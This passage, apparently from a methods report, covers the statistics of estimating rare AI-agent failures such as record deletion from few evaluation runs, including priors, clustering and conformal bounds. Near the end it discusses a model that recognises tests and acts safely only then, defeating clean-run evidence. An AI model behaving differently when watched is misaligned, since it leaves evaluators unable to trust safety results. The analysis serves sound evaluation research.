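The formula cannot be used with one run, because a single score has no spread. *RangeFactory* (2026), which builds simulated networks for testing hacking ability, ran each model once per task and notes that a single run cannot estimate how much results vary within a task. An evaluator can still learn a good deal about the level from one run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, a single eleven-cent probe of an unseen task reduced the typical error in predicting its token use from 161% to 36%. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)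 But an evaluator with only the probe run could not have calculated the 36%, because estimating the typical error of such predictions requires repeated measurements.

Evaluators can therefore improve short tests, without more runs per task, by estimating the spread from several similar tasks together. If an evaluator runs ten similar tasks twice each and σ is the same for all of them, the pooled estimate of σ has ten degrees of freedom instead of one, and the multiplier for the next run of any task falls from 15.6 to 2.7. Evaluators need to check the assumption of equal spread, though, because scores often vary more on tasks where they are higher.

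### The prior on the spread

The t interval also has a Bayesian derivation. For a fixed σ and a flat prior on μ, the next score is normal around x̄ with variance σ²(1 + 1/n). The evaluator then averages over the posterior for σ, which mixes narrow bell curves with wide ones, and the wide ones supply the heavy tails. If the prior density for σ is proportional to 1/σᵖ, the result is a t distribution with

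ν = n + p − 2

degrees of freedom, centred on x̄, with the scale s√(1 + 1/n) × √((n − 1)/ν). Setting p = 1 gives ν = n − 1 and reproduces the interval above exactly.

The choice of p has little effect near the middle of the distribution but a large effect in the tail. The table gives the probability, after five runs, that the next score lies more than two, four or eight sample standard deviations above the mean.

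| Prior density for σ | ν | Above x̄ + 2s | Above x̄ + 4s | Above x̄ + 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/σ² | 5 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| Proportional to 1/σ | 4 | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0.09% |
| Constant | 3 | 10.6% | 2.5% | 0.40% |
| None: x̄ and s treated as exact | – | 2.3% | 0.003% | Practically zero |

At two standard deviations, the highest probability given by the three priors is about twice the lowest. The ratio rises to five at four standard deviations and eighteen at eight. It keeps growing because, far out in the tail, doubling the distance divides the probability by roughly 2^ν, which is 32 under the 1/σ² prior but only 8 under the constant one. Treating the estimates as exact is much worse than using any of these priors. It gives a 1 in 30,000 chance of passing the four-deviation threshold, while the three priors give chances between 1 in 40 and 1 in 210.

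The priors 1/σ² and 1/σ both come from Harold Jeffreys. *Objective Priors* (2011) explains that his general rule gives 1/σ² when applied to μ and σ together, while treating them separately gives 1/σ. *Variance prior forms for high-dimensional Bayesian variable selection* (2018) criticizes the joint version because it acts like an earlier experiment in which the sample variance was zero. With one unknown mean, this adds one degree of freedom and no scatter, so the agent looks more consistent than its runs alone indicate. Jeffreys recommended the separate treatment, and *Overall Objective Priors* (2015) also recommends 1/σ for a normal mean and standard deviation.

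A constant prior on the standard deviation is flat only on that scale, like the uniform prior on an event rate, so its apparent caution depends on the choice of scale. An evaluator who used a flat prior on the variance instead would get 6.1% for the four-deviation threshold, not 2.5%. The 1/σ prior is flat in log σ, so it gives the same answer whether the evaluator works with the variance or the standard deviation. It is the best default of the three, and its intervals have exact coverage, but its 1.1% still depends on the choice of prior as well as the data.

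More runs help if the threshold stays where it is. With twenty runs, the three priors put the chance of exceeding x̄ + 4s between about 0.03% and 0.07%. Earlier models can help too. A prior worth ν₀ degrees of freedom with typical spread s₀ combines with the new runs as

pooled variance = (ν₀s₀² + (n − 1)s²)/(ν₀ + n − 1).

If ν₀ is 10 and s₀ equals s, the 1.1% falls to about 0.13%. An evaluator who reports this figure has used more evidence about the earlier models than about the new one.

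For the ten graded runs, the upper end of the 95% interval lies between 52 and 56 under all three priors. If the company would intervene only at a grade of 60 or more, the interval is informative in the sense defined for pass/fail forecasts. The same calculation is misleading when used to predict a deletion. A grade of 100 is seven standard deviations above the mean, and the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives it a probability of about 0.005%. The rule of succession gave 8.3% from the same ten runs, scored as clean or not.

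The grades contain more information than the count, but not that much more. The smaller figure depends on the bell curve holding at seven standard deviations, far beyond any grade the evaluator has seen. Suppose the agent misreads its instructions once in fifty runs and then deletes everything it can reach. A set of ten runs would contain no such failure 82% of the time, and its grades would look ordinary. Five runs are enough to establish where most scores fall, but they provide almost no evidence about the shape of the tail. Extreme-value methods model the tail directly, but they need additional evidence to do so.

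### Scores that no bell curve fits

When scores have a maximum, a prediction interval based on the normal distribution can extend past it. On The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, AISI reports that the older Mythos checkpoint averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, including three that completed all 32. The other seven therefore averaged about 18 steps. If all seven had stopped at the same point, s would be 6.9, and any variation among them would make it larger. The upper end of the 95% interval is therefore at least 38 steps, although the attack has only 32.

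Cutting the interval off at 32 hides the problem without fixing it, because a normal curve can't represent several identical scores at the maximum. A better forecast has two stages. The evaluator first estimates the probability that the next attempt reaches step 32, which is 33% given a uniform prior and three completions in ten attempts. The evaluator can then fit a separate distribution to the number of steps in the incomplete attempts, though these provide only seven data points.

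A cluster of scores at the bottom of the scale may have nothing to do with the agent. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on a commercial hacking lab with 27 targets. Eight ended with at most one target reached, because network connections dropped or tools hung. The mean and standard deviation of those ten scores would reflect the lab's reliability more than the model's skill. The paper instead reports the best of the ten, which is in effect the best of two, since these faults spoiled the other eight. An evaluator should decide before the test which failures count against the agent. *RangeFactory* reruns attempts that infrastructure faults interrupted, but counts a refusal, an early stop or an exhausted budget as a failure of the agent. Rerunning only the attempts with disappointing scores would make the sample useless for prediction.

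Severity ratings are harder to treat as numbers. When a human or a language model rates transcripts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severe and irreversible), the ratings have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) finds that researchers largely agree that ordinary numerical models are wrong for a single rating item, but still argue about using them for averages of many related items. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, compare these models with the *ordered probit*, which assumes a hidden normal variable and estimates the cut-points that separate the ratings. Treating the ratings as ordinary numbers can reverse the order of two groups' averages.

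Suppose that ten runs receive eight ratings of 1, one of 2 and one of 4. The mean is 1.4, s is 0.97 and the 95% t interval is −0.9 to 3.7. It includes ratings that do not exist and leaves out the 4 that occurred in one run of ten. With so few runs, there is a simpler remedy than an ordered probit, which is to extend Laplace's rule to five categories by adding one to each count:

P(rating r in the next run) = (number of runs rated r + 1)/(n + 5).

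This gives a 20% probability of a 4 or a 5 and a 6.7% probability of a 5. No 5 has been observed, so the 6.7% comes entirely from the prior, as with a clean record. Adding ½ to each count instead of 1 lowers it to 4%. The calculation makes this dependence on the prior visible, and it does not require the ratings to be equally spaced.

### Raw scale or log scale

Some quantities, such as token use, have no upper limit and a long tail on one side. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the token use of eight models on 500 software problems, with four runs per problem. On average, the run that used the most tokens on a problem used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, but some runs used up to 30 times as many as others on the same problem. Token use also varied more from run to run on problems that required more tokens.

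If a quantity's spread grows with its level, it probably varies by factors rather than by fixed amounts, and its logarithm may be close to normal. The evaluator can then compute the t interval for the logarithms and exponentiate the endpoints. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) shows that exact coverage also holds for distributions that have the required form after taking logs. Pooling requires equal spread across tasks, which is also often more plausible on the log scale.

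Suppose five runs of a safety test use 1, 2, 2, 4 and 8 million tokens, and the evaluator has to set a budget for the next run.

| | Raw scale | Log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | 3.4 million | 2.6 million |
| 95% interval | −5.1 to 11.9 million | 0.24 to 29 million |
| Chance of more than 8 million | 10% | 13% |
| Chance of more than 20 million | 0.3% | 4.0% |

The choice of scale hardly affects the chance of exceeding 8 million, the highest value observed, but it changes the chance of exceeding 20 million fourteenfold, as much as a bad choice of prior would. The five figures are not enough to determine which scale is right. They are only about four times as likely under the best-fitting log-normal curve as under the best-fitting normal curve, which is weak evidence for the log scale.

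The reasons to prefer logs here come from outside the sample. Token use cannot be negative, and Bai and colleagues found thirtyfold differences between runs. For a score such as the number of records an agent altered, taking logs may be impossible, because many runs will score zero and zero has no logarithm. Adding one to every score first avoids this problem but introduces another arbitrary choice. The evaluator should choose the scale before seeing the results. Otherwise a developer can try both scales and report whichever gives the more reassuring upper limit.

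### Forecasts from rank alone

An evaluator who does not want to assume any curve can use the order of the scores. If the n observed runs and the next one are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, each of the n + 1 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. So

P(the next run exceeds the highest of n) = 1/(n + 1).

For the next m runs, the highest of all n + m scores is equally likely to belong to any run, and m of those runs are still to come:

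P(any of the next m runs exceeds the highest of n) = m/(n + m).

After ten graded runs, the probability of a new highest grade is 9.1% in the next run, 50% in the next ten and 91% in the next hundred. These figures don't depend on a prior, a bell curve or the choice of scale, since taking logs, for example, leaves the order unchanged. In the token example, the chance that the sixth run uses more than 8 million tokens is 1/6, or 17%. But rank alone doesn't indicate whether a new record would be 9 million tokens or 900 million.

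If scores can tie, 1/(n + 1) is an upper limit, because a run that equals the record does not exceed it. The probability is also an average over all the samples the test might have produced. Using it after seeing the particular scores requires a further assumption, that the next score is equally likely to fall in each of the n + 1 gaps between and beyond the observed ones. *Direct Nonparametric Predictive Inference Classification Trees* (Alharbi, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi, 2021) attributes this assumption to Hill. It is sensible for someone who knows nothing else about the scores, but someone who knows that the highest grade so far was 98 out of 100 should put the chance of exceeding it below 1/(n + 1).

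Graphs often shade the range from the lowest to the highest score. Under Hill's assumption, this range contains the next score with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), because it leaves out two of the n + 1 gaps. AISI shades this range when it plots progress on The Last Ones against tokens used. For three of the models, it has 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. Without ties, the shaded band would contain a further run with probability 87.5% up to that point and 67% after it. If the band narrows there, the reason may be the smaller number of runs rather than more consistent performance by the model.

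### Nineteen, thirty-nine and fifty-nine runs

These probabilities determine how many runs an evaluator needs for a 95% claim without assuming a distribution.

| Claim | Condition | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| The next score will be below the highest so far | n/(n + 1) ≥ 0.95 | 19 |
| The next score will be between the lowest and the highest | (n − 1)/(n + 1) ≥ 0.95 | 39 |
| At least 95% of all future scores are below the highest | 1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95 | 59 |

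The ten graded runs are too few for any of these. Their highest grade is a 91% upper bound for the next run. A two-sided 95% interval needs 39 runs without assuming a normal distribution. The t formula, which makes that assumption, gives a usable interval with five runs, 34 fewer.

The figure of 59 is for a *tolerance bound*, a limit that lies above at least a chosen share of the whole distribution, with a chosen confidence. Samuel Wilks worked out the method in 1941. Let q be the score that 95% of future scores fall below. The highest of n runs fails as a bound only if all n runs fall below q, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability is 5.1% for 58 runs and 4.8% for 59, so 59 is the fewest runs that give 95% confidence. The calculation is the same as for the exact confidence bound for clean runs, with "exceeds the highest score" as the event. For ten runs that bound is 25.9%, so the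 highest score is above at least 74.1% of the distribution with 95% confidence.

*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) points out that Wilks's limits are often more extreme than necessary, because the evaluator has to choose a whole-numbered rank. For example, the second-highest score needs at least 93 runs to qualify as a 95/95 bound. With 92, the evaluator has to use the highest score, which gives 99% confidence. A two-sided 95/95 interval from the lowest score to the highest also needs 93 runs. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* calculates that with 100 runs, this interval covers 95.3% of the distribution with 95% confidence.

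Nuclear engineers use the 95/95 bound when they simulate reactor accidents, and they have argued about whether it is good enough. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that an analyst who repeats the procedure will often get a higher limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated sets of 59 runs. About half the sets had a higher maximum than the set before. This matches the formula m/(n + m), which equals one half when n = m = 59.

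This is a fair objection to treating the bound as a ceiling, but it does not show that the bound's guarantee fails. The guarantee allows up to 5% of scores to lie above the bound, and any of the 59 new runs could land there. By the 2013 paper's formula, the guarantee should hold for about 952 of its 1,000 sets. Pál and Makai propose a sign test instead, which counts how many results fall on the acceptable side of a fixed limit. That test is better if the company already knows what grade would be intolerable, and it turns the scores back into pass/fail data.

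### The link to conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* extends the ranking argument to cases where each run has its own forecast. Machine-learning researchers now use it on language models that act as judges. As *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) explains, the usual version starts by measuring how far the model's predictions were from the true values in a separate *calibration set*, a collection of examples whose true values are available. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), the judge rates a text from 1 to 5, and the error is the absolute difference between that rating and the rounded average of human ratings.

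To get a prediction set with coverage of at least 1 − α, the evaluator sorts the n differences from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new text, the set contains every rating within that distance of the judge's own. If the distance is 1 and the judge gives a 4, the set is 3, 4 and 5. The guarantee holds because the new difference is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, apart from ties. With 18 calibration examples and 95% coverage, the formula asks for the 19th smallest of 18 differences, which does not exist. With 19 examples, it selects the largest. This is the same minimum as for a one-sided bound on the next score, and if the method ranks the scores themselves instead of differences, the two procedures are identical.

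*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (Hulsman, 2022) traces this connection back to the tolerance limits of the 1940s. The 95% from 19 examples is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn. For a particular set, there is a 38% chance (0.95¹⁹) that the share of future cases covered is below 95%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases are covered needs 59 examples. On average, the largest of 59 differences covers 59/60 of new cases, or 98.3%.

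According to *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the guarantee depends on the calibration and test examples being exchangeable. Calibrating a judge on one agent's transcripts and using it on another's can break this condition. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only for average coverage. Hulsman distinguishes this from coverage for each kind of input, which no finite interval for a numerical outcome can guarantee without further assumptions. If 3% of an agent's transcripts show severe harm, a judge's prediction sets could miss the true rating on every one of them and still have 95% coverage overall.

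## When trials are not independent copies of one another

The pass/fail formulas treat n runs as exchangeable trials with one event rate θ, an assumption that larger evaluations rarely meet. Suppose the evaluator extends the deletion test from one task to ten, writes one prompt per task, runs each prompt ten times and again sees no deletions. Entering these results in the earlier formulas as 100 clean runs lowers the exact 95% upper bound from 25.9% to 3.0%, but much of that improvement may be illusory.

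The basic model can fail in three ways. If runs of the same prompt resemble each other, they provide less evidence than n independent runs would, and every interval computed from n is too narrow. If tasks have different event rates, there is no single θ, so a posterior fitted to all the runs describes an average task and gives wrong forecasts for individual tasks. If test conditions differ from conditions in use, the formulas still predict further runs of the test, but they do not predict behavior in use, however large n is.

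Runs of the same task resemble each other, often because tasks differ. If one prompt leads to a deletion half the time and another never does, a prompt's first result helps predict its second.

### What a hundred clean runs are worth

Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if they always have the same outcome. If one outcome has variance σ², the average of r runs has a variance made up of r variances and r(r − 1) covariances:

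[rσ² + r(r − 1)ρσ²]/r² = (σ²/r) × (1 + (r − 1)ρ).

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (r − 1)ρ the *design effect* and use it when they interview several people in each household or village. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the number of independent runs that would estimate the average rate equally well. With ten runs per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the hundred runs give about as much information as 18 independent runs. The upper bound is about 15% instead of 3.0%. With ρ = 1, each prompt counts as one trial and the bound returns to 25.9%.

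Running 100 different prompts once each would make both r and the design effect equal to 1, whatever ρ is. New prompts are therefore a better use of runs than repetitions for estimating the average rate across tasks. Repetitions are still necessary to find out how often a particular prompt causes harm.

### How strongly runs cluster in practice

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave four models about 225 prompts from a safety benchmark, five from each risk category. A shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0, the least random setting. A deeper test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

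In the shallow test, 81.7% of prompt–model pairs had no failures, and a small number of pairs accounted for most of the failures. The clustering is clearest for the worst model, which failed in 31.9% of its runs. If those runs had been independent and equally likely to fail, about 32% of its prompts would have had three clean runs (0.681³). About two-thirds did, close to the 68% expected if every prompt either always failed or never failed. At this setting, the second and third runs of a prompt added very little information.

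The deeper test found intermittent failures on prompts that had looked safe after three runs, and for most prompts the estimates settled only after 20 to 50 runs. Broadwater also reports that the estimated failure probability rose with the number of runs. Independent runs with a fixed failure rate would not produce this rise on average, because the observed share of failures is unbiased at any sample size. The share of prompts with at least one failure, however, must rise with more runs, which is a sounder reason for repeating prompts.

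Clustering also occurs among different prompts from a common source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured its effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of each school maths question from a template. Across repeated draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten variants from each of ten templates. An interval calculated as if the problems were independent was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its coverage fell from 99% to 51%.

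Qiu used separate pilot questions to estimate ρ at 0.74. With that value, the design effect predicts that the standard deviation will grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but the measured factor was 3.5. The 100-template draws varied less than the textbook formula assumes because they used up much of a limited pool. A version of the formula that accounted for the pool predicted the factor almost exactly.

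Correlations can also be much weaker. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ between tasks from the same repository was only 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. Results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, provided the tasks came from at least two repositories.

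An evaluator who takes all the tasks from a few sources cannot estimate ρ from that test alone. When Qiu tried to correct the intervals by resampling whole repositories, coverage was 53% with two repositories and zero with one, since a single repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Widening the intervals with the pilot value of ρ worked much better for average success, but less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage on ten templates reached only 76%. The second measure is closer to what a safety evaluator needs to know about an attacker who can retry.

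Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows why it matters whether prompts or responses are counted. It reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts, with five responses for each prompt. Counting prompts gives a rate of 1.2%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.3% to 3.1%. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, then between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%. Treating 20 harmful responses as independent would narrow the interval to 0.7% to 1.9%. That would be too narrow, because 20 responses to only four prompts are much closer to four independent observations than to 20.

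### What a hierarchical model does instead

The design effect is exact for the variance of an average. But when no trial has produced an event, a bound depends on the probability of seeing no events, which ρ does not determine.

Two cases with ρ = 0.5 can have very different exact upper bounds on the average deletion rate. In the first, most prompts never cause a deletion and the rest cause one slightly more than half the time. A susceptible prompt would almost certainly cause a deletion within a few runs, so later runs add almost no information, and the bound is about 15%. In the second, a few prompts always cause a deletion and all the others share the same low rate. Every run helps test that low rate, and the bound is about 5%.

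A *hierarchical model* gives each task its own event rate and also describes how those rates vary. Bowyer and colleagues use this one:

θₜ ~ Beta(dμ, d(1 − μ)),

where θₜ is the rate for task t, μ is the average rate across tasks and d measures how tightly the rates bunch around μ. In this model, two runs of the same task have the correlation ρ = 1/(d + 1). The number of events in each task follows the Beta–binomial distribution, so the evaluator can update μ and d without knowing any θₜ.

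The table shows the model's results for the ten prompts with ten clean runs each, using a uniform prior on μ and a fixed value of ρ.

| ρ | 95% upper bound on the average rate | Event in the first run of a new prompt | Event in the next run of a tested prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 19.9% | 6.8% | 0.08% |

Ignoring the differences between tasks causes errors in both directions. After 100 clean runs, the rule of succession gives a 1.0% chance of an event in the next run, whatever the prompt. At ρ = 0.5, this estimate is three times too low for a new prompt and three times too high for one that has already had ten clean runs.

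We cannot tell from the hundred runs which row of the table applies. Five deletions would suggest strong clustering if they all came from one prompt and weak clustering if they came from five different prompts, but a clean record has no deletions to compare. Under the uniform prior on μ, the clean record is about seven times as likely at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0. This is mostly because the prior gives substantial weight to high average rates, at which a hundred clean runs are plausible only if the runs are strongly clustered.

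The prior on d therefore strongly affects the results when there are few tasks. Bowyer and colleagues give d an exponential distribution with mean 1, which puts a 63% probability on ρ being above 0.5. For the ten prompts, this prior gives about a 5% chance of an event in the first run of a new prompt, and an upper bound of about 16%. Both figures are five times what the evaluator would get by treating all the runs as independent. The same prior puts the probability of a ρ as low as the 0.037 that Qiu measured across repositories at about one in 200 billion. It may suit several questions about one passage of text, but it is a poor choice for loosely related tasks. Estimating ρ from similar tests of earlier models is better than accepting this default, although ρ for a rare harm may differ from ρ for ordinary success.

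### Simulations and tests of hierarchical models

Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on clustered questions using simulated data, with the same sample sizes as in their experiment on independent questions. They drew an average success rate from a uniform distribution and d from the exponential distribution, generated a success rate for each task, and then simulated the answers. They compared the hierarchical model with the five methods from the earlier experiment, which ignore the clusters, and with *clustered standard errors*, which add the products of deviations within each task to the usual variance.

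Only the hierarchical model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Intervals based on clustered standard errors, which are often recommended for grouped questions, covered too little in small samples. Clustered standard errors, like ordinary ones, shrink to zero when no failures are observed.

As in the experiment on independent questions, the Bayesian model used the same priors as the simulation, so its success does not show that an exponential prior on d is right for a real safety test.

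Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, used real results instead. They took 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded trials per task, kept only five trials per task, and tried to predict results over 60 attempts. One target was the probability that all 60 attempts at a task succeed. If "success" means a clean run, this is the chance of 60 clean runs in a row.

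The direct method estimates the chance of 60 successes in 60 trials by raising a task's observed success rate to the 60th power. It therefore gives a task with five successes in five trials a 100% chance, the same certainty that a zero-width error bar implies. Tironi and colleagues instead fitted a mixture of Beta distributions to the success rates of all the tasks together. Averaged over this target and the chance of at least one success, the typical error fell from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on one group of maths tasks, from 14.8 to 6.6 on another, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 graduate-level science questions.

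The larger gain with thousands of questions is plausible, because it is easier to estimate how rates vary with more tasks, but the models and the difficulty also differed between the groups. With only 30 maths tasks, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct estimates were better once there were at least as many trials as attempts to be predicted. The method also needs some observed events. It fits the Beta mixture by maximum likelihood, so if no events were observed, the best fit is an event rate of zero for every task.

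*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt a separate Beta posterior, which avoids assumptions about how tasks vary. This is useful for finding the worst prompt, which an average refusal rate can hide. On 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, GPT-4o mini refused most of them nearly every time, yet there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time.

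Separate posteriors make less sense for the ten clean prompts. With uniform priors, each prompt's estimated rate is 8.3% no matter how many other prompts were also clean, and the upper bound for the worst of the ten is 38%. Kher and colleagues restrict their conclusions to the prompts in the benchmark and suggest hierarchical modelling to share information between prompts.

### When more clean tests lower confidence

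A hierarchical model still assumes that runs of one task are independent once the task's rate is known. This assumption can be false if, for example, a faulty scoring script misses every deletion in a test and makes all the runs look clean.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied software whose failures may come in bursts. Their model has two unknowns: the overall failure rate x and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. The runs are independent if λ equals x. If λ is 1, either every run in the test fails or none does, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − x however long the test is.

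Suppose the evaluator gives 90% probability to independent runs with an event rate of 1%, and 10% to fully dependent runs with a rate of 20%. A clean record of n runs has probability 0.99ⁿ in the first case and 0.80 in the second.

| Clean runs | Probability that the rate is 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 500 | 7% |

Five hundred clean runs would be very surprising from an agent that fails independently in 1% of runs, but not if something makes all the runs come out the same way. Seeing them therefore makes the evaluator more confident in the second, more dangerous explanation.

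Salako and Zhao found the same pattern under the least favourable prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. In their baseline case, the assessor is 75% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to show that it is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor has any doubt that the tests are free of positive dependence, failure-free tests raise confidence in the 1 in 10,000 bound at first but eventually lower it.

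The decline disappears if the software might have no faults at all. Let q be the prior probability of that, g the prior probability of positive dependence and b the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. As clean runs accumulate, confidence levels off at

q/(q + (1 − b)g).

With q = 70%, g = 10% and a very small b, the limit is 87.5%. More clean runs cannot raise it, because a test that cannot show failures produces the same endless clean record as faultless software. An evaluator can raise the limit by planting a deletion and confirming that the scoring script detects it, which reduces g.

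Observed failures can also help. In an example about self-driving cars, Salako and Zhao show that confidence can eventually approach certainty if there have been a few failures, but not if there have been none. A failure followed by a long series of successes is evidence against bursts. However, each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed.

### Four milestones with ten failures each

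Dependence takes a different form in multi-step tasks, because what happens after a failure affects how many chances the agent gets. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues examined this in their October 2026 reanalysis of the published test with ten failed runs at each of four milestones. In such a test, the evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each milestone, so the agent doesn't have to reach that point by itself.

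An attempt here is one try at one milestone. At 97.5% confidence, the forty failures show that an agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts in use, if every failure sends it back to the start. If the agent keeps its progress, this limit holds for only 10 attempts.

The calculation starts with the highest success rate that the record allows. If each milestone has the same success rate p, the probability of forty failures is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which equals 2.5% when p is 8.8%. An agent that returns to the start after each failure has to pass four milestones in a row. Among B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a sequence could begin, and each has a probability of p⁴, or 0.006%. The total risk is therefore at most

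(B − 3) × p⁴,

which stays below 1% up to B = 169. A computer-assisted calculation that avoids some double counting extends the limit to 185.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes anywhere in the series. With p = 8.8%, the probability of at least four is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. Whether the agent keeps its progress therefore changes the permitted number of attempts by a factor of about 17, and a report that gives only the forty failures omits this information. Real agents may fall between the two cases, for example if they can save their work at some milestones but not at others.

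Both limits require the success rate in each attempt to stay below the tested rate *regardless of what happened before*, so a cap on the average rate is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition, such as a particular tool working that day, holds 8.8% of the time, and every attempt succeeds when it holds and fails otherwise. Each milestone alone still has a success rate of 8.8%. But an agent that keeps its progress has an 8.8% chance of completing all four milestones in four attempts, compared with 0.006% if the attempts were independent.

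Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also rely on what they call the transport assumption, that success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as those in actual use. The forty runs do not test this assumption. They cite earlier work in which estimates built from milestones understated how often agents completed the whole task. The calculation also does not account for the possibility that the agent might find a route that skips a milestone.

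### From the test to use

The same gap exists for a test of a single task. Let s be the share of use that takes place under the test's conditions, and U an upper bound on the event rate under those conditions. If the evaluator knows nothing about the event rate in the rest of use, it could be anything up to 100%, and the bound for all use is

sU + (1 − s).

Suppose that s is 90%. Ten clean runs, with U = 25.9%, give a bound of 33%. A hundred independent clean runs give 13%, and no amount of further testing can bring the bound below 10%. The evaluator cannot learn s from the test results. If the evaluator assumes nothing about how use relates to the test, s could be zero, and clean tests then put no bound on the event rate in use.

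Engineers who assess self-driving cars handle part of this problem by limiting their claims to stated conditions. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count results separately for each combination of conditions, such as daytime city driving on dry roads with a particular software version. They describe the assumption of independent, identically distributed trials as "only approximate, at best" even within one combination, because successive decisions on a journey affect each other. An evaluator of an AI agent can similarly list users, tools, permissions and types of task, and limit the forecast to the combinations tested.

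If the agent's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested, test runs may be exchangeable with each other but not with any run in use. Kaur considers a model that recognises that it is being tested and follows one policy throughout. All the trials are then observations of that policy, so together they cannot provide more information about the model's safety than knowing that policy would.

The strength of the evidence from clean runs depends on how reliably the model recognises a test. Suppose a model never deletes records when it recognises a test and deletes them half the time when it does not. If it recognises 90% of test runs, independently of each other, it has only a 0.6% chance of producing a hundred clean runs, so a hundred clean runs would be strong evidence against its being such a model. If it recognises 99%, the chance is 61%. If it recognises all of them, the chance is 100%,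 the same as for a model that never deletes anything, so no number of clean runs can distinguish the two.

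## Checking whether a conclusion about rare events comes from the data or the prior

Even if the ten runs are exchangeable with every run in use, a conclusion about rare events may come almost entirely from the prior. An evaluator can check this with a *prior sensitivity analysis*, which recomputes the conclusion under a stated set of reasonable priors.

### The procedure

1. State the claim as a number. Nobody can check "deletions are rare", but an evaluator can check "there is at least a 95% probability that θ is below 1 in 1,000".
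2. Before the test, name the priors that a reasonable assessor could hold, and give a reason for including each.
3. Compute the probability of the claim under each prior, both before and after the trials.
4. Report the lowest and highest values.
5. Give a verdict. The claim is "supported" if every prior gives it the required probability after the trials and at least one did not do so before. It is "contradicted" if the same holds for its opposite. In all other cases it is "decided by the prior".

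Naming the priors before the test stops an evaluator from dropping the inconvenient ones afterwards. The values those priors give before the trials also matter, because they can be similar even for a claim that nobody has tested.

### Ten clean runs under five priors

The set below contains the three default priors that give a posterior after a clean record, and two priors for assessors who think a deletion may be practically impossible. One of these two is the earlier prior, which puts half its probability on a rate of exactly zero. The other is Beta(0.01, 1), which puts almost all its probability close to zero.

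| Prior | θ below 40%, after ten clean runs | θ below 1 in 1,000, before | θ below 1 in 1,000, after | Event in the next 1,000 runs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 99.6% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% |
| Jeffreys | 99.9% | 2% | 11% | 90% |
| Neutral | 99.9% | 6% | 24% | 79% |
| Half on zero, half uniform | Over 99.9% | 50% | 92% | 8% |
| Beta(0.01, 1) | Over 99.9% | 93% | 96% | 4% |

If a claim needs a probability of at least 95% to count as supported, the ten runs support the claim that the event rate is below 40%. The uniform prior gave that claim a probability of only 40% before the test. The runs contradict the claim that the agent deletes records at least half the time, since its probability after the runs is 0.05% or less under all five priors.

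The prior determines how probable it is that θ is below 1 in 1,000. That probability ranges from 1% to 96% across the priors, and the assessors who end up confident were mostly confident before they saw the data. The forecast for the next thousand runs also depends on the prior, with an event almost certain under the uniform prior and unlikely under the last two.

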